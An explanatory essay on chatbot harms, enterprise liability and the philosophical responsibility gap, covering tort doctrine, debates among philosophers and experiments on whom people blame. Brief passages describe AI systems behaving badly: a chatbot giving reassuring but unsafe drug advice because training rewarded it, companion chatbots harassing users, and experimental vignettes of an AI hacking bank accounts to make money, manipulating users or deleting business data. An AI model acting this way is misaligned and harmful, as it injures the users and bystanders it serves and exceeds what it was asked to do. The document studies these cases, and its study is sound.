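# Enterprise liability and the responsibility gap for harms caused by chatbots

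## How a chatbot's answer can injure someone, and what liability means

A chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language. People ask chatbots about their medicines, debts and legal troubles, and some act on the answers. When a wrong answer harms someone, it can seem that nobody is to blame, because no person chose the words. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for blame. Lawyers have an older way of dealing with similar harms. Under the principle of enterprise liability, a business should pay for the injuries characteristic of its activity, whether or not it was at fault. Whether such payment closes the gap, and whether it gives AI companies a reason to build safer systems, depends partly on how chatbots work and partly on what courts mean by liability.

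### How companies build and release a chatbot

Conventional software follows instructions that programmers wrote, so an engineer who finds a dangerous answer in a pharmacy program can usually trace it to a line of code or an entry in a table. A chatbot runs on a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and nobody writes that function by hand. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the model as a vast array of numbers, called weights, whose workings remain largely opaque even to specialists.

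The developer, the company that trains the model, first gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Engineers choose the model's structure, but the weights start more or less random. A training program then feeds in a fragment such as "The cat sat on a", compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the guess is slightly better next time. After a very large number of repetitions, the model can predict text well but can do nothing else.

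Fine-tuning, a further round of training, makes the model useful. In the simplest version, annotators write good answers and the developer trains the model on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's judgments of answers scores the chatbot's attempts, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to favor answers that score well. Developers use the same techniques to suppress dangerous behavior. People supply the examples and a way of scoring, but the chatbot uses its weights to generate answers to new questions, and nobody has read those answers in advance.

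The last layer is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives along with every conversation. The deployer, the business that offers the chatbot to users, often writes its own. Sometimes the developer and deployer are the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT. In other cases the deployer licenses a model and reaches it through an API, which lets the deployer's software send text to a model running on another company's computers. The user is the person who types the questions. A bystander doesn't use the chatbot but may be harmed by what a user does with its answer.

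How much control a developer keeps after release depends on whether it publishes the model's weights. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can watch for problems, retrain the model, and cut off a user or a deployer. Ramakrishnan considers these measures imperfect but substantial. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

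### Why nobody foresees the particular answer

Developers test their models before release, but users can phrase a question in endless ways, a deployer's system prompt changes the chatbot's behavior, and safety training can weaken over a long conversation. The right answer also depends on who is asking. In Ramakrishnan's example, a chatbot supplies the heights of tall buildings, which is harmless for most people but dangerous for a user who has just talked about suicide.

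This difficulty is common with medicines. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 milligrams of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The study tested models on prescriptions for invented patients. Without special training, deleting the patient's details hardly changed the models' accuracy, so the models can't have made much use of them. Training on patient profiles raised accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points over the same training without the profiles.

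Some chatbot errors probably start with gaps in what people have written down. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) compared, for 574 drugs, how often reference texts name the conditions a drug treats and how often they name its contraindications, the conditions that rule the drug out. Wikipedia articles named about 20% of the sampled uses and 10% of the sampled contraindications, and abstracts of medical research were just as lopsided. Language models were uneven in the same way. Between a model with half a billion weights and one with 14 billion, accuracy on uses rose by 18.3 points, while accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5 and stayed close to guessing. These models are small by commercial standards, and the test covered diseases that rule out a drug rather than pairs of drugs, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a chatbot on a pharmacy's website, but the mechanism plausibly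 does. A chatbot can call a medicine safe because the warning was rare in the text it learned from, even if no employee wrote anything false. Looking up safety questions in official US drug labels was a partial remedy, raising accuracy by 15.8 points where the label stated the fact.

A company can know in advance the rate at which its chatbot gives unsafe answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded four chatbots on 222 questions and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Newer models have replaced those four, but performance is still uneven. *WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on women's health, found that nearly all of them recognized an emergency, while the pass rate for recognizing that a patient must not have a treatment ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%. A company with figures like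 these knows that some customers will get a dangerous answer, but not which customers or what the answer will say.

Alignment researchers try to reduce such rates, among other things. Alignment here means making an AI system reliably act as intended and without wronging users or others, including in situations it was not trained on. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides AI risks into alignment failures, where the system's goals differ from the ones people gave it, capability failures, where it malfunctions, and misuse by people with bad intentions. Under this scheme, if a chatbot missed a drug warning because the warning was rare in its training text, that would be a capability failure. If it called the drugs safe because training had rewarded reassuring answers, that would be closer to an alignment failure. The broader definition covers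 both, and the customer who took the pills cannot tell which one occurred.

### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who wants compensation for an injury will usually sue in tort, the part of the law that deals with wrongs between private parties. In the United States this is mostly state law, which judges built up case by case, and the details vary. In Ramakrishnan's reading, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. She must show that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard of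 proof than a prosecutor has to meet.

Duty is seldom in dispute when a motorist hits a pedestrian. Negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so duty is harder to establish for those losses than for bodily injury. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly built sales chatbot that defrauds a consumer, and concludes that the consumer would have no claim against anyone under existing negligence doctrine.

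To decide on breach, a court compares the company's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. That conduct includes how the company tested the model, what it knew about error rates, and how it responded to complaints. A bad answer is evidence about that conduct but may not be enough on its own. The rest of the evidence is mostly in the company's files and is expensive to obtain. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, the jury should be allowed to find for the injured person without further proof of carelessness. He concedes that in egregious cases the injured person would probably find the proof anyway, so the benefit would be cheaper lawsuits and better settlements.

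Causation has two parts. The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm. Because the model is opaque, a company can truthfully say that it had no way of predicting a particular answer. Lior replies that foreseeability depends on how generally one describes the harm. Developers know that their systems make mistakes and sell them anyway, so Lior would have courts ask only whether harm of that general type was foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the exact answer. However, almost any injury becomes foreseeable if the description is loose enough. "Some harm from a chatbot" seems too loose to be useful, while "this wrong answer about these two drugs" is so specific that every company would escape liability. A description between the two, such as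 "unsafe advice about combining medicines", is a better basis for the argument, and at that level the published error rates count against the company.

### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. The injured person must still show that the defendant's activity or product caused her injury, and some forms of strict liability have other requirements.

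The intuition behind strict liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003), is that if I make a mess on your property, I should clean it up, however hard I tried to avoid making it. The case for negligence is that everyone who leaves the house occasionally makes a mess in other people's lives, so people can reasonably demand only care from each other. Courts have traditionally put blasting with dynamite under strict liability and driving under negligence. A blaster who took every sensible precaution therefore still pays when the explosion cracks a neighbor's wall, but an equally careful driver does not pay for an accident.

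People can be liable without being morally to blame under negligence as well as strict liability, because the standard of reasonable care in negligence is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, recounts the leading case, about a farmer whose neighbors had warned him that his hayrick might catch fire. He tried to reduce the risk, made it worse, and burned down some cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because a reasonable person would have done better.

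### What liability is for

Two aims dominate discussion of tort. Compensation moves the cost of an injury from the person who suffered it to someone else. Deterrence gives people who create risks a reason to reduce them. (Courts sometimes punish as well, by awarding extra damages for outrageous conduct.)

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that lawsuits are a very expensive way to compensate injured people, and that they help only those whose injurer is both a wrongdoer and able to pay. He thought people would do better to insure themselves. If Holmes was right, much of the case for liability has to rest on deterrence. Suppose a safety check costing $90 would prevent $100 of expected injury. A company saves $10 by running the check if it will have to pay for the injury, but saves $90 by skipping it if it will never have to pay.

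### Being to blame, having to explain, having to pay

People use "responsible" for all three of these, and arguments about AI go wrong when they slide from one to another.

On the usual view, blame requires control and knowledge. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a guest who breaks a valuable Ming vase. He is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it, or if he had no way of knowing that it stood behind the door he opened. The duty to explain oneself comes before blame and requires less. A driver who runs into a parked car owes the owner an account of what happened, even if that account is a good excuse, such as that the steering failed despite regular servicing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to people who direct AI agents: others may demand that they explain and justify their instructions, and they can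 be blamed only if the explanation fails.

Owing damages is also different from deserving blame. The farmer had to pay although he had done his best, and the careful blaster has to pay although he did nothing wrong. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone deserves blame but owes no damages. A company might therefore owe money for a chatbot's answer even if nobody who works there deserves blame. It might also owe its customers an explanation when no court would order it to pay.

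This is why a responsibility gap differs from a liability gap, which is a harm that seems to call for compensation although no legal rule makes anyone pay. A rule that makes the company pay closes the liability gap almost by definition, at least if the company has the money. Its effect on blame is disputed, and there may be more than one responsibility gap to close. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count four, one of which is missing blame.

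### The pharmacy case

An invented case will help compare the legal rules. A pharmacy chain (the deployer) offers its customers a chatbot built on a model it licenses from another company (the developer). A customer asks the chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, and it wrongly tells her that the combination is safe. She takes both and is physically injured as a result. Nobody at either company wrote or expected that answer.

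## The philosophical argument over whether anyone is to blame

Two companies and many employees were involved in the pharmacy customer's injury, but none of them chose the answer that hurt her. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn cause harms for which nobody deserves blame. In much of the later debate, writers attack his premises or try to repair them.

### Matthias's argument

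Matthias observes that blame for ordinary machines depends on control. An operating manual lets the user predict what the machine will do, so the user takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a working candle is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because the user can't be expected to control an explosion. Occasionally neither is to blame, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. People accept that this was nobody's fault and share the cost.

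Learning machines, according to Matthias, make this situation common. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since it went into service, so nobody could have predicted or prevented that particular wait. The argument has four steps:

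1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or knowledge of, what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. The machine cannot bear blame either.
4. So some of the harm that learning machines cause is harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Matthias focuses mostly on the lack of control. Part of it comes from opacity, since the designer of a neural network (the kind of model behind a chatbot) can only test it and observe its outputs. A machine that keeps learning in use must also make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Supervision often doesn't help. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no pathologist, where requiring a pathologist to check its diagnoses would defeat the purpose. He says little about whether the machine itself could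 bear blame, since he thinks the gap concerns human responsibility.

Chatbots only partly fit this picture. They are as opaque as Matthias would expect, but a commercial chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between updates, and most of what it seems to remember about a customer is stored text that the software feeds back in. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use, though it cannot test every question they will ask.

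Matthias also considers the obvious reply that manufacturers know how often their machines fail. He answers in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. This is probably the weakest point in his argument, because knowing the odds is often enough for blame. Someone who drives through a town at twice the speed limit doesn't know whether she will hit anyone, but that doesn't excuse her. A pharmacy chain that knows how often its chatbot gives unsafe answers is in a similar position, at least if the rate is high and the chain could have lowered it.

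### Weapons, punishment and other things that can go missing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument its most influential form in *Killer Robots* (2007), which asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. In the central passage, quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Sparrow argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its designers or the officer who ordered its use. An army could blame the officer anyway, but it would sometimes be blaming him for things he had no control over. Nobody can punish a machine, so nobody can hold it responsible either.

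Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He thought a just war requires someone who can answer for the people killed in it, and that killing without such a person treats the enemy like vermin. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that an army can show respect in other ways, above all by not killing civilians. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, he would rather change the convention under which using them is disrespectful than give them up. He extends the reply to civilian machines, where it seems at least as strong. Most pharmacy customers would presumably choose a lower chance of injury over a guarantee that someone would be to blame if they were injured.

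Danaher (2016), in *Robots, law and the retribution gap*, turns from war to punishment. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and many legal philosophers think they are right to. As robots cause more harm, people will look for wrongdoers behind the robots, but often no one will deserve punishment. Danaher calls this the retribution gap. Experiments can test the psychological half of his argument. The other half depends on a demanding standard of guilt, under which people deserve retributive punishment only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it, or were grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. If the pharmacy chain's testing was somewhat inadequate, its managers might deserve criticism, and might lose a negligence suit, without deserving punishment.

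Punishment and blame are not the only things that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias described just one gap, in culpability, and they add three:

- A gap in moral accountability opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software produced a diagnosis.
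- A gap in public accountability opens when citizens cannot get an explanation from a government agency, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works.
- A gap in active responsibility opens when the people who build or use a system don't recognize their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Their example is a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are not her concern.

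In the pharmacy case, the customer may care as much about getting an explanation as about who is to blame. The gap in active responsibility matters most for safety because it exists before anyone is hurt.

### Whether lack of control is an excuse

Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle by herself. She can't predict what it will do and makes no effort to find or reduce the risks, but she sends it out, and it injures some bystanders. Nobody would excuse her just because the vehicle steered itself, since she had full control over the decision to send it out. Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness, recklessness or malice, so a responsibility gap can exist only where everyone involved took due care.

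People who believe in the responsibility gap therefore face a dilemma. They can insist that a machine's autonomy excuses careless people too, which is hard to accept. Or they can agree with Königs that it doesn't, but then they have to identify conduct that autonomy does excuse and that would deserve blame if the machine were an ordinary one. Königs thinks nobody has clearly identified any, though he doesn't deny that gaps exist.

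Johannes Himmelreich disputed the premise about control more directly in *Responsibility for killer robots* (2019). He argued that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm even if nobody approves each shot. Similarly, the pharmacy chain can't choose the chatbot's words, but it can decide whether the chatbot answers questions about combining medicines or passes them to a pharmacist. If the chatbot had passed the question on, the customer would not have read that answer.

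For many chatbot injuries, blame depends on whether the companies were careful enough. Blame is harder to assign when they were careful. Suppose the developer tested its model with pharmacists, the chain blocked every risky question it could think of, both told customers how often the chatbot is wrong, and the answer still got through. According to Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard and others would call this a mere accident, for which people should not look for a culprit. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly compare such cases to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers and courts have agreed on standards of care for bridges, but nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. They also worry that if engineers set the standard,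 the engineers will sincerely but wrongly conclude that they are blameless.

The careful company's case counts as a gap only if it differs from an accident. Himmelreich, as Königs reports, defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. A pharmacist who told the customer that the two medicines were safe together would normally be to blame, whereas no human does what lightning does, so a lightning strike leaves no gap. Königs objects that this test depends on which human one imagines, since a pharmacist who relied on a misprinted reference book would not be to blame. The objection is fair, but the test does explain why people react differently to a wrong answer than to a lightning strike. They treat advice as something that somebody ought to have gotten right. Their reaction shows that they expect to find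 a culprit, but it doesn't show that there should have been one.

### Whether a company can deserve blame

The arguments so far have mostly been about individual people. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List defends the view that a company can be an agent in its own right, with goals and decisions that don't reduce to those of any one employee. On this view, a company can bear responsibility if it can recognize a moral choice, get the relevant information, and control what it does.

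List's view bears on the premise that nobody has enough knowledge and control. Suppose the pharmacy chain's testers measured the rate of unsafe answers but had no say over the launch, while the managers who approved the launch never saw the figure. No single person had both the knowledge and the control, so each has at least a partial excuse, but the company had both. *Responsibility Gaps* borrows an image from the philosopher Philip Pettit to describe such cases: blaming only individuals leaves a deficit in the moral accounting books, and blaming the company makes up the deficit.

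Critics of corporate blame often say that a company has no soul to blame and no body to kick. It feels no guilt, and its shareholders, employees or customers ultimately pay any fine, though most of them did nothing wrong. A defender of List can answer that blame has purposes other than making someone feel guilty. Unlike the elevator, a company can acknowledge a criticism, fire someone, and change its procedures. Whether that means it deserves blame or is only a useful target for it remains disputed. Either way, List's view makes the company a candidate for blame, but calling it an agent doesn't put it at fault if the company as a whole took all reasonable care.

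List applies the same reasoning to machines and tentatively accepts that an AI system could one day meet the conditions for responsibility. Until then, he suggests, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. His proposal is close to a philosophical argument for the legal rules that make companies pay.

### When blame is spread out or hard to trace

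In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. A chatbot's answer depends on the people who gathered the training text, the annotators, the developer's testers, the employee who wrote the pharmacy's system prompt, and the manager who approved the launch.

A true responsibility gap requires that everyone's conduct was acceptable, but cases where people are to blame can look the same from outside. If an engineer at the developer knew that the model missed drug warnings and left this out of the documentation, she is to blame, even if the customer never learns her name. If ten people each cut a small corner, each deserves a little blame, though the injury seems too large for any of the shares. According to Königs, no responsible person exists in a true gap,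 while in the other cases at least one does, but it is hard to find them or judge how much they did wrong. He expects this difficulty to be especially bad with AI, because nobody is sure how much effort a careful developer should put into reducing risks. Some people will get more blame than they deserve and others less.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate the two problems less sharply. They point out that bureaucracies and corporations could leave nobody culpable long before machine learning, because each official can have a legitimate excuse. They argue that AI makes this old problem worse by adding opacity to complexity. Their history seems right, and it suggests that learning matters less than Matthias thought and that some of what people call AI responsibility gaps also occur in large organizations without AI.

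Better records, such as test results, logs of changes to the system prompt and notes of who approved what, help when blame exists but is hard to trace. They can't identify a culprit in a true gap, where no one is to blame. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, describe how the parties to a complex technology deflect blame. Engineers say that they only built it and that others decide how to use it, while users say that they used it as intended. The three authors reply that although no party has complete control, many have some, and each can have duties that match its share. A party that can't fix a problem may still have a duty to report it. The pharmacy chain can't retrain the developer's model, but it can tell the developer about dangerous answers, and it deserves blame if it noticed them and didn't report them.

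### Assertions and promises that nobody stands behind

Most of these arguments were first made about elevators, vehicles and weapons. Löhr thinks chatbots create a gap of their own because they talk. When a friend says the bank is open on Sunday, she commits herself to that being true. If it isn't, she owes an apology or an excuse to the person she told, rather than to the public. A promise also creates an obligation to the person who received it. Philosophers of language call assertions and promises speech acts, meaning things people do by speaking. A chatbot produces sentences that look like assertions and promises, but it seems unable to take on the obligations that come with them.

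The usual solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy through which the company speaks. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He rejects it for more advanced chatbots that learn from their users. He imagines a future Alexa whose manual warns that it will make mistakes for about a year while it adapts. The owner tells it to have the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong. The product isn't defective, because it is meant to learn from its mistakes, so Amazon doesn't owe an apology for this failure. The owner naturally complains to Alexa, which can apologize but has nothing at stake.

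Löhr argues that treating harms caused by chatbots as accidents won't help. People can decline to look for a culprit after a crash, but they can't make sense of a conversation without treating the other side as committed to what it says. Löhr prefers to widen the concept of responsibility to include chatbots. The alternative is to say that chatbots don't really assert or promise anything, which would leave people without words for what chatbots do.

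The argument makes a better case that something is odd than that companies are not to blame. It relies on a product that learns after sale and comes with a warning that it will. The pharmacy's chatbot has neither feature. The chain put it on its own website to answer its own customers, and a customer who reads the answer reasonably takes it as the pharmacy's, so the case is much closer to the socks than to the oven. Löhr himself says that a company becomes liable for a defective product if the errors continue after the learning period. Widening the concept of responsibility to include the chatbot would also do little for the customer, because a chatbot cannot pay her and nobody gives anything up when it apologizes.

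### What companies can watch and change after release

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Löhr's. They discuss companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The title refers to Goethe's novel about a young man's suicide, which people at the time linked to a series of real suicides. The paper uses a deliberately undemanding standard of responsibility, under which people have a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm.

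Voinea and her coauthors compare a novelist, a video game company, and a chatbot company. Goethe had complete control over his novel's text while he was writing it, but after publication he couldn't see how people read it or change the copies they owned. A video game company can observe its users and intervene, as Riot Games did when it analyzed players' behavior in *League of Legends* to identify abuse. A chatbot company has less control than either over the exact words a user will see, but they think this doesn't make it less responsible, because it can monitor conversations as they happen, spot recurring kinds of harm, and update the chatbot. When the company behind the companion app Replika found that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, for example, it reduced their capacity for erotic roleplay.

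A chatbot's design also affects whether its company is to blame. A companion chatbot that tells a user how much it missed her yesterday draws on the habits of human friendship, and the company profits from keeping her attached. If users then confuse fiction with reality, the company could have foreseen it.

This is a strong answer to Matthias's claim about control, though its strength has little to do with fiction. His elevator manufacturer had handed over the machine, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps possession of it and decides anew each day to keep it running. After the first complaint about a dangerous pair of medicines, a second injury is much harder to excuse. Voinea and her coauthors add that if grave harms recur despite serious efforts to prevent them, the responsible course may be to withdraw the product.

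Their argument applies poorly to a developer that has published its weights. They acknowledge that monitoring also misses sarcasm and context, and software that searches for signs of distress may not flag a confident wrong answer about two medicines. Most importantly, they blame companies for failing to take reasonable steps. By that standard, a company that took all of those steps and still caused an injury is not to blame, which leaves open whether anyone is.

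### Whether payment without fault can close a gap in blame

Some legal rules would make even the careful company pay. Danaher thinks that either a combination of strict and vicarious liability (liability for a wrong that someone else committed) or a social insurance fund could fill gaps in compensation. He considers the retribution gap much harder to fill, and a thought experiment supports him. If the injured customer received the same sum from a taxpayer-financed fund, she would be compensated, but nobody would think the taxpayers were to blame. So paying doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy, and a check from the pharmacy chain doesn't show that the chain did wrong.

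Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against what they call legal solutionism, the belief that a new liability rule solves the problem. Knowing who pays doesn't settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next injury. A rich company may treat damages as a cost of business, and dangerous conduct that happens to hurt nobody leads to no payment. They think public shaming and political pressure sometimes work better.

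There is also a case that payment can close or at least shrink the gap in blame. Löhr allows that a new law could supply the missing conditions for holding someone accountable, and that people would then say the law had bridged the gap. Blame depends partly on what people have agreed to expect of each other. Once a law makes drug advice the pharmacy's responsibility, wrong advice may start to look like a broken obligation instead of bad luck. Much depends on whether people take the law to forbid harming customers or only to set a price for it. On the first reading, a company that harms a customer has done something wrong, however careful it was, while on the second it meets its obligation in full by paying.

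Companies might also accept responsibility voluntarily. Matthias says that people who put an ordinary machine into operation signal that they accept responsibility for it, and *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could do the same for AI by declaring it. For example, a pharmacy chain could announce that it stands behind every answer its chatbot gives. If an answer then harmed a customer, the chain would owe that customer money and an apology, and it would deserve blame for breaking its word if it refused. But the announcement would not make the chain guilty of the original mistake.

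Königs instead asks what would be left to worry about. He separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, and he doubts that it is always unjust to make blameless people pay for harm they caused. Custers and his coauthors likewise list prevention and benefit alongside fault as grounds for responsibility, and the party that profits from a chatbot may in fairness owe something. If the customer receives what she is owed and careless companies still face blame, the remaining gap consists of cases where someone was hurt even though everyone was careful. People may still wish there were someone to blame in these cases, but Königs finds it odd to want more guilt in the world just to satisfy that wish.

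On balance, the argument that payment closes only the gap in compensation is the stronger one for the first injury. But the company learns about the problem from each claim. By the twentieth payment for the same wrong answer, it cannot say that it didn't know, and failing to fix the chatbot is careless. Requiring payment without proof of fault could also make it harder to learn what happened, because a customer who doesn't need that proof has less reason to ask for the company's files.

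## Experiments on whom people blame for harm done by machines

Researchers test the psychological half of Danaher's argument by describing an incident to volunteers and asking how responsible each party is. The answers can show whether people feel that nobody is to blame, but not whether anybody deserves blame, because many people can agree in blaming someone innocent. The answers are still relevant to what a company risks when its chatbot hurts someone, because jurors and customers come from the same public as the volunteers.

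### Generals, doctors and drivers

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapted Sparrow's example of a war crime. Their 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot drops a bomb on a column of surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for others it was an AI system capable of making its own decisions. All rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a seven-point scale.

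The average rating for the pilot and the general together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI. If people thought as Matthias and Sparrow do, they would have given low ratings to both the AI pilot and the general who sent it. Participants rated the AI pilot lower than the human pilot, but its average was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan. They rated the general higher when he had sent a machine. People seem to want to assign a certain amount of blame, as Danaher supposed, and to be willing to assign some of it to software. Still, the general did not receive all of the blame that the AI pilot was spared, since participants held him less responsible than a human pilot who did the bombing himself. The experiment used a single, flagrant crime, and it didn't measure blame for the company that built the AI, which would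 be the closest match to a chatbot's developer.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 Americans a medical or military scenario in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm, either under supervision or alone. On a scale from 0 to 3, the wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet participants mostly doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or count as retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, without which a machine can't pay damages. A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar answers. Participants also held the manufacturer and the other parties around the machine responsible, all to a similar degree.

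Lima and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish a machine may really want someone to correct it, since participants did think machines could learn from their wrongdoing. Their data give this little support, because participants who believed machines could reform wanted no more punishment than those who didn't (the correlation was −0.02).

Cars allow a cleaner comparison because a person and a machine can do the same job. Awad and colleagues, in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), described cars with a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a human or a machine. When both made an error, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human. When both were human or both were machines, participants blamed the two similarly. But Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, cite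 other driving studies in which people blamed the automated system more.

A person who works alongside a machine can attract extra blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a bank's lending team, made up of either two people or one person and an AI system, that made a harmful mistake such as discriminating against applicants. They held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the partner was an AI, even when they imagined being that person themselves. The best-fitting explanation was that participants thought the AI had little autonomy. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments.

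People may hold someone more responsible without punishing them more. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants thought people who followed AI advice were more responsible than people who followed human advice, but punished both groups about equally. Even so, if a pharmacy chain had a pharmacist check its chatbot's answers, the pharmacist might get blame that belongs to the chain.

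### Chatbots that give bad advice or break the law

Petersen and Almor (2025) report the experiment closest to the pharmacy case in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They told 122 students at the University of South Carolina about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people follow the advice and are hospitalized, and one person dies. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students gave the company an average of 70 for responsibility, the AI 49 and the patients 43.

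Students disagreed about how responsible the AI was, which the average obscures. The most common answers were 0, 50 and 100. Some apparently thought that software can't be responsible at all, while others thought the AI was entirely responsible. They agreed more about the company, although the story may have influenced their answers by ending with the families preparing to sue it. Few seem to have felt that nobody was to blame.

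Carro and Lagnado varied how much an AI decided for itself. Their participants, from Britain and the United States, read about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. In the first of five experiments, with 50 participants, blame averaged 78 out of 100 for the AI and 45 for the user. The second compared this story with one in which the user orders the hacking, where blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. Ratings were almost the same whether the AI chose only the method or the goal as well. In the third experiment, an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. Participants rated that person's blame at 94, compared with about 74 for an AI that had made the same decision.

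The fourth experiment added a developer, which had either skipped its security tests or ignored the results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. They blamed the user less, especially when the user had only asked for money, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants rated each party separately, so they could have blamed the developer without blaming the user any less. This suggests that evidence of a company's carelessness could protect an injured customer from blame, though it might not stop people from blaming the machine.

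But this developer was plainly careless, and the philosophical dispute is mostly about companies that took every reasonable precaution. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) comes closest to describing such a company, in an experiment about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The company had complied with government policies, and participants still assigned it between 23% and 29% of the responsibility. A company can comply with policies without taking every reasonable precaution, however, so this doesn't settle how people would judge one that had done everything it could.

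Some people blame the machine first. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined manipulative behavior by chatbots. In a scenario about opaque reasoning, thirteen participants held the model responsible, eleven the company and two the user. These numbers are small, but they differ from earlier research on deceptive websites and apps, in which users overwhelmingly blamed the company or its designers. Some participants in the 2025 study also saw disclaimers, such as a warning that the system may be wrong, as an attempt by the company to deflect blame.

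### Where mock jurors put the machine's share

A court can't order a chatbot to pay damages, so a juror who blames the chatbot has to put that blame somewhere else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where it goes. They taught 199 Americans a simplified version of the legal test for fault and gave each of them two of four scenarios:

- a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice
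- a weight-loss plan from an AI that harmed a man with kidney problems
- a leaked manuscript
- an AI system that deleted business data

Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Then they learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. One of them assigned 65% of the fault to the system that deleted the data and declined to blame its company separately. But people blamed the AI more often when the researchers had given the company a causal role in the harm. The AI got some fault in nearly 40% of answers about those scenarios, the manuscript and the data, but in only 10% to 16% of answers about the other two.

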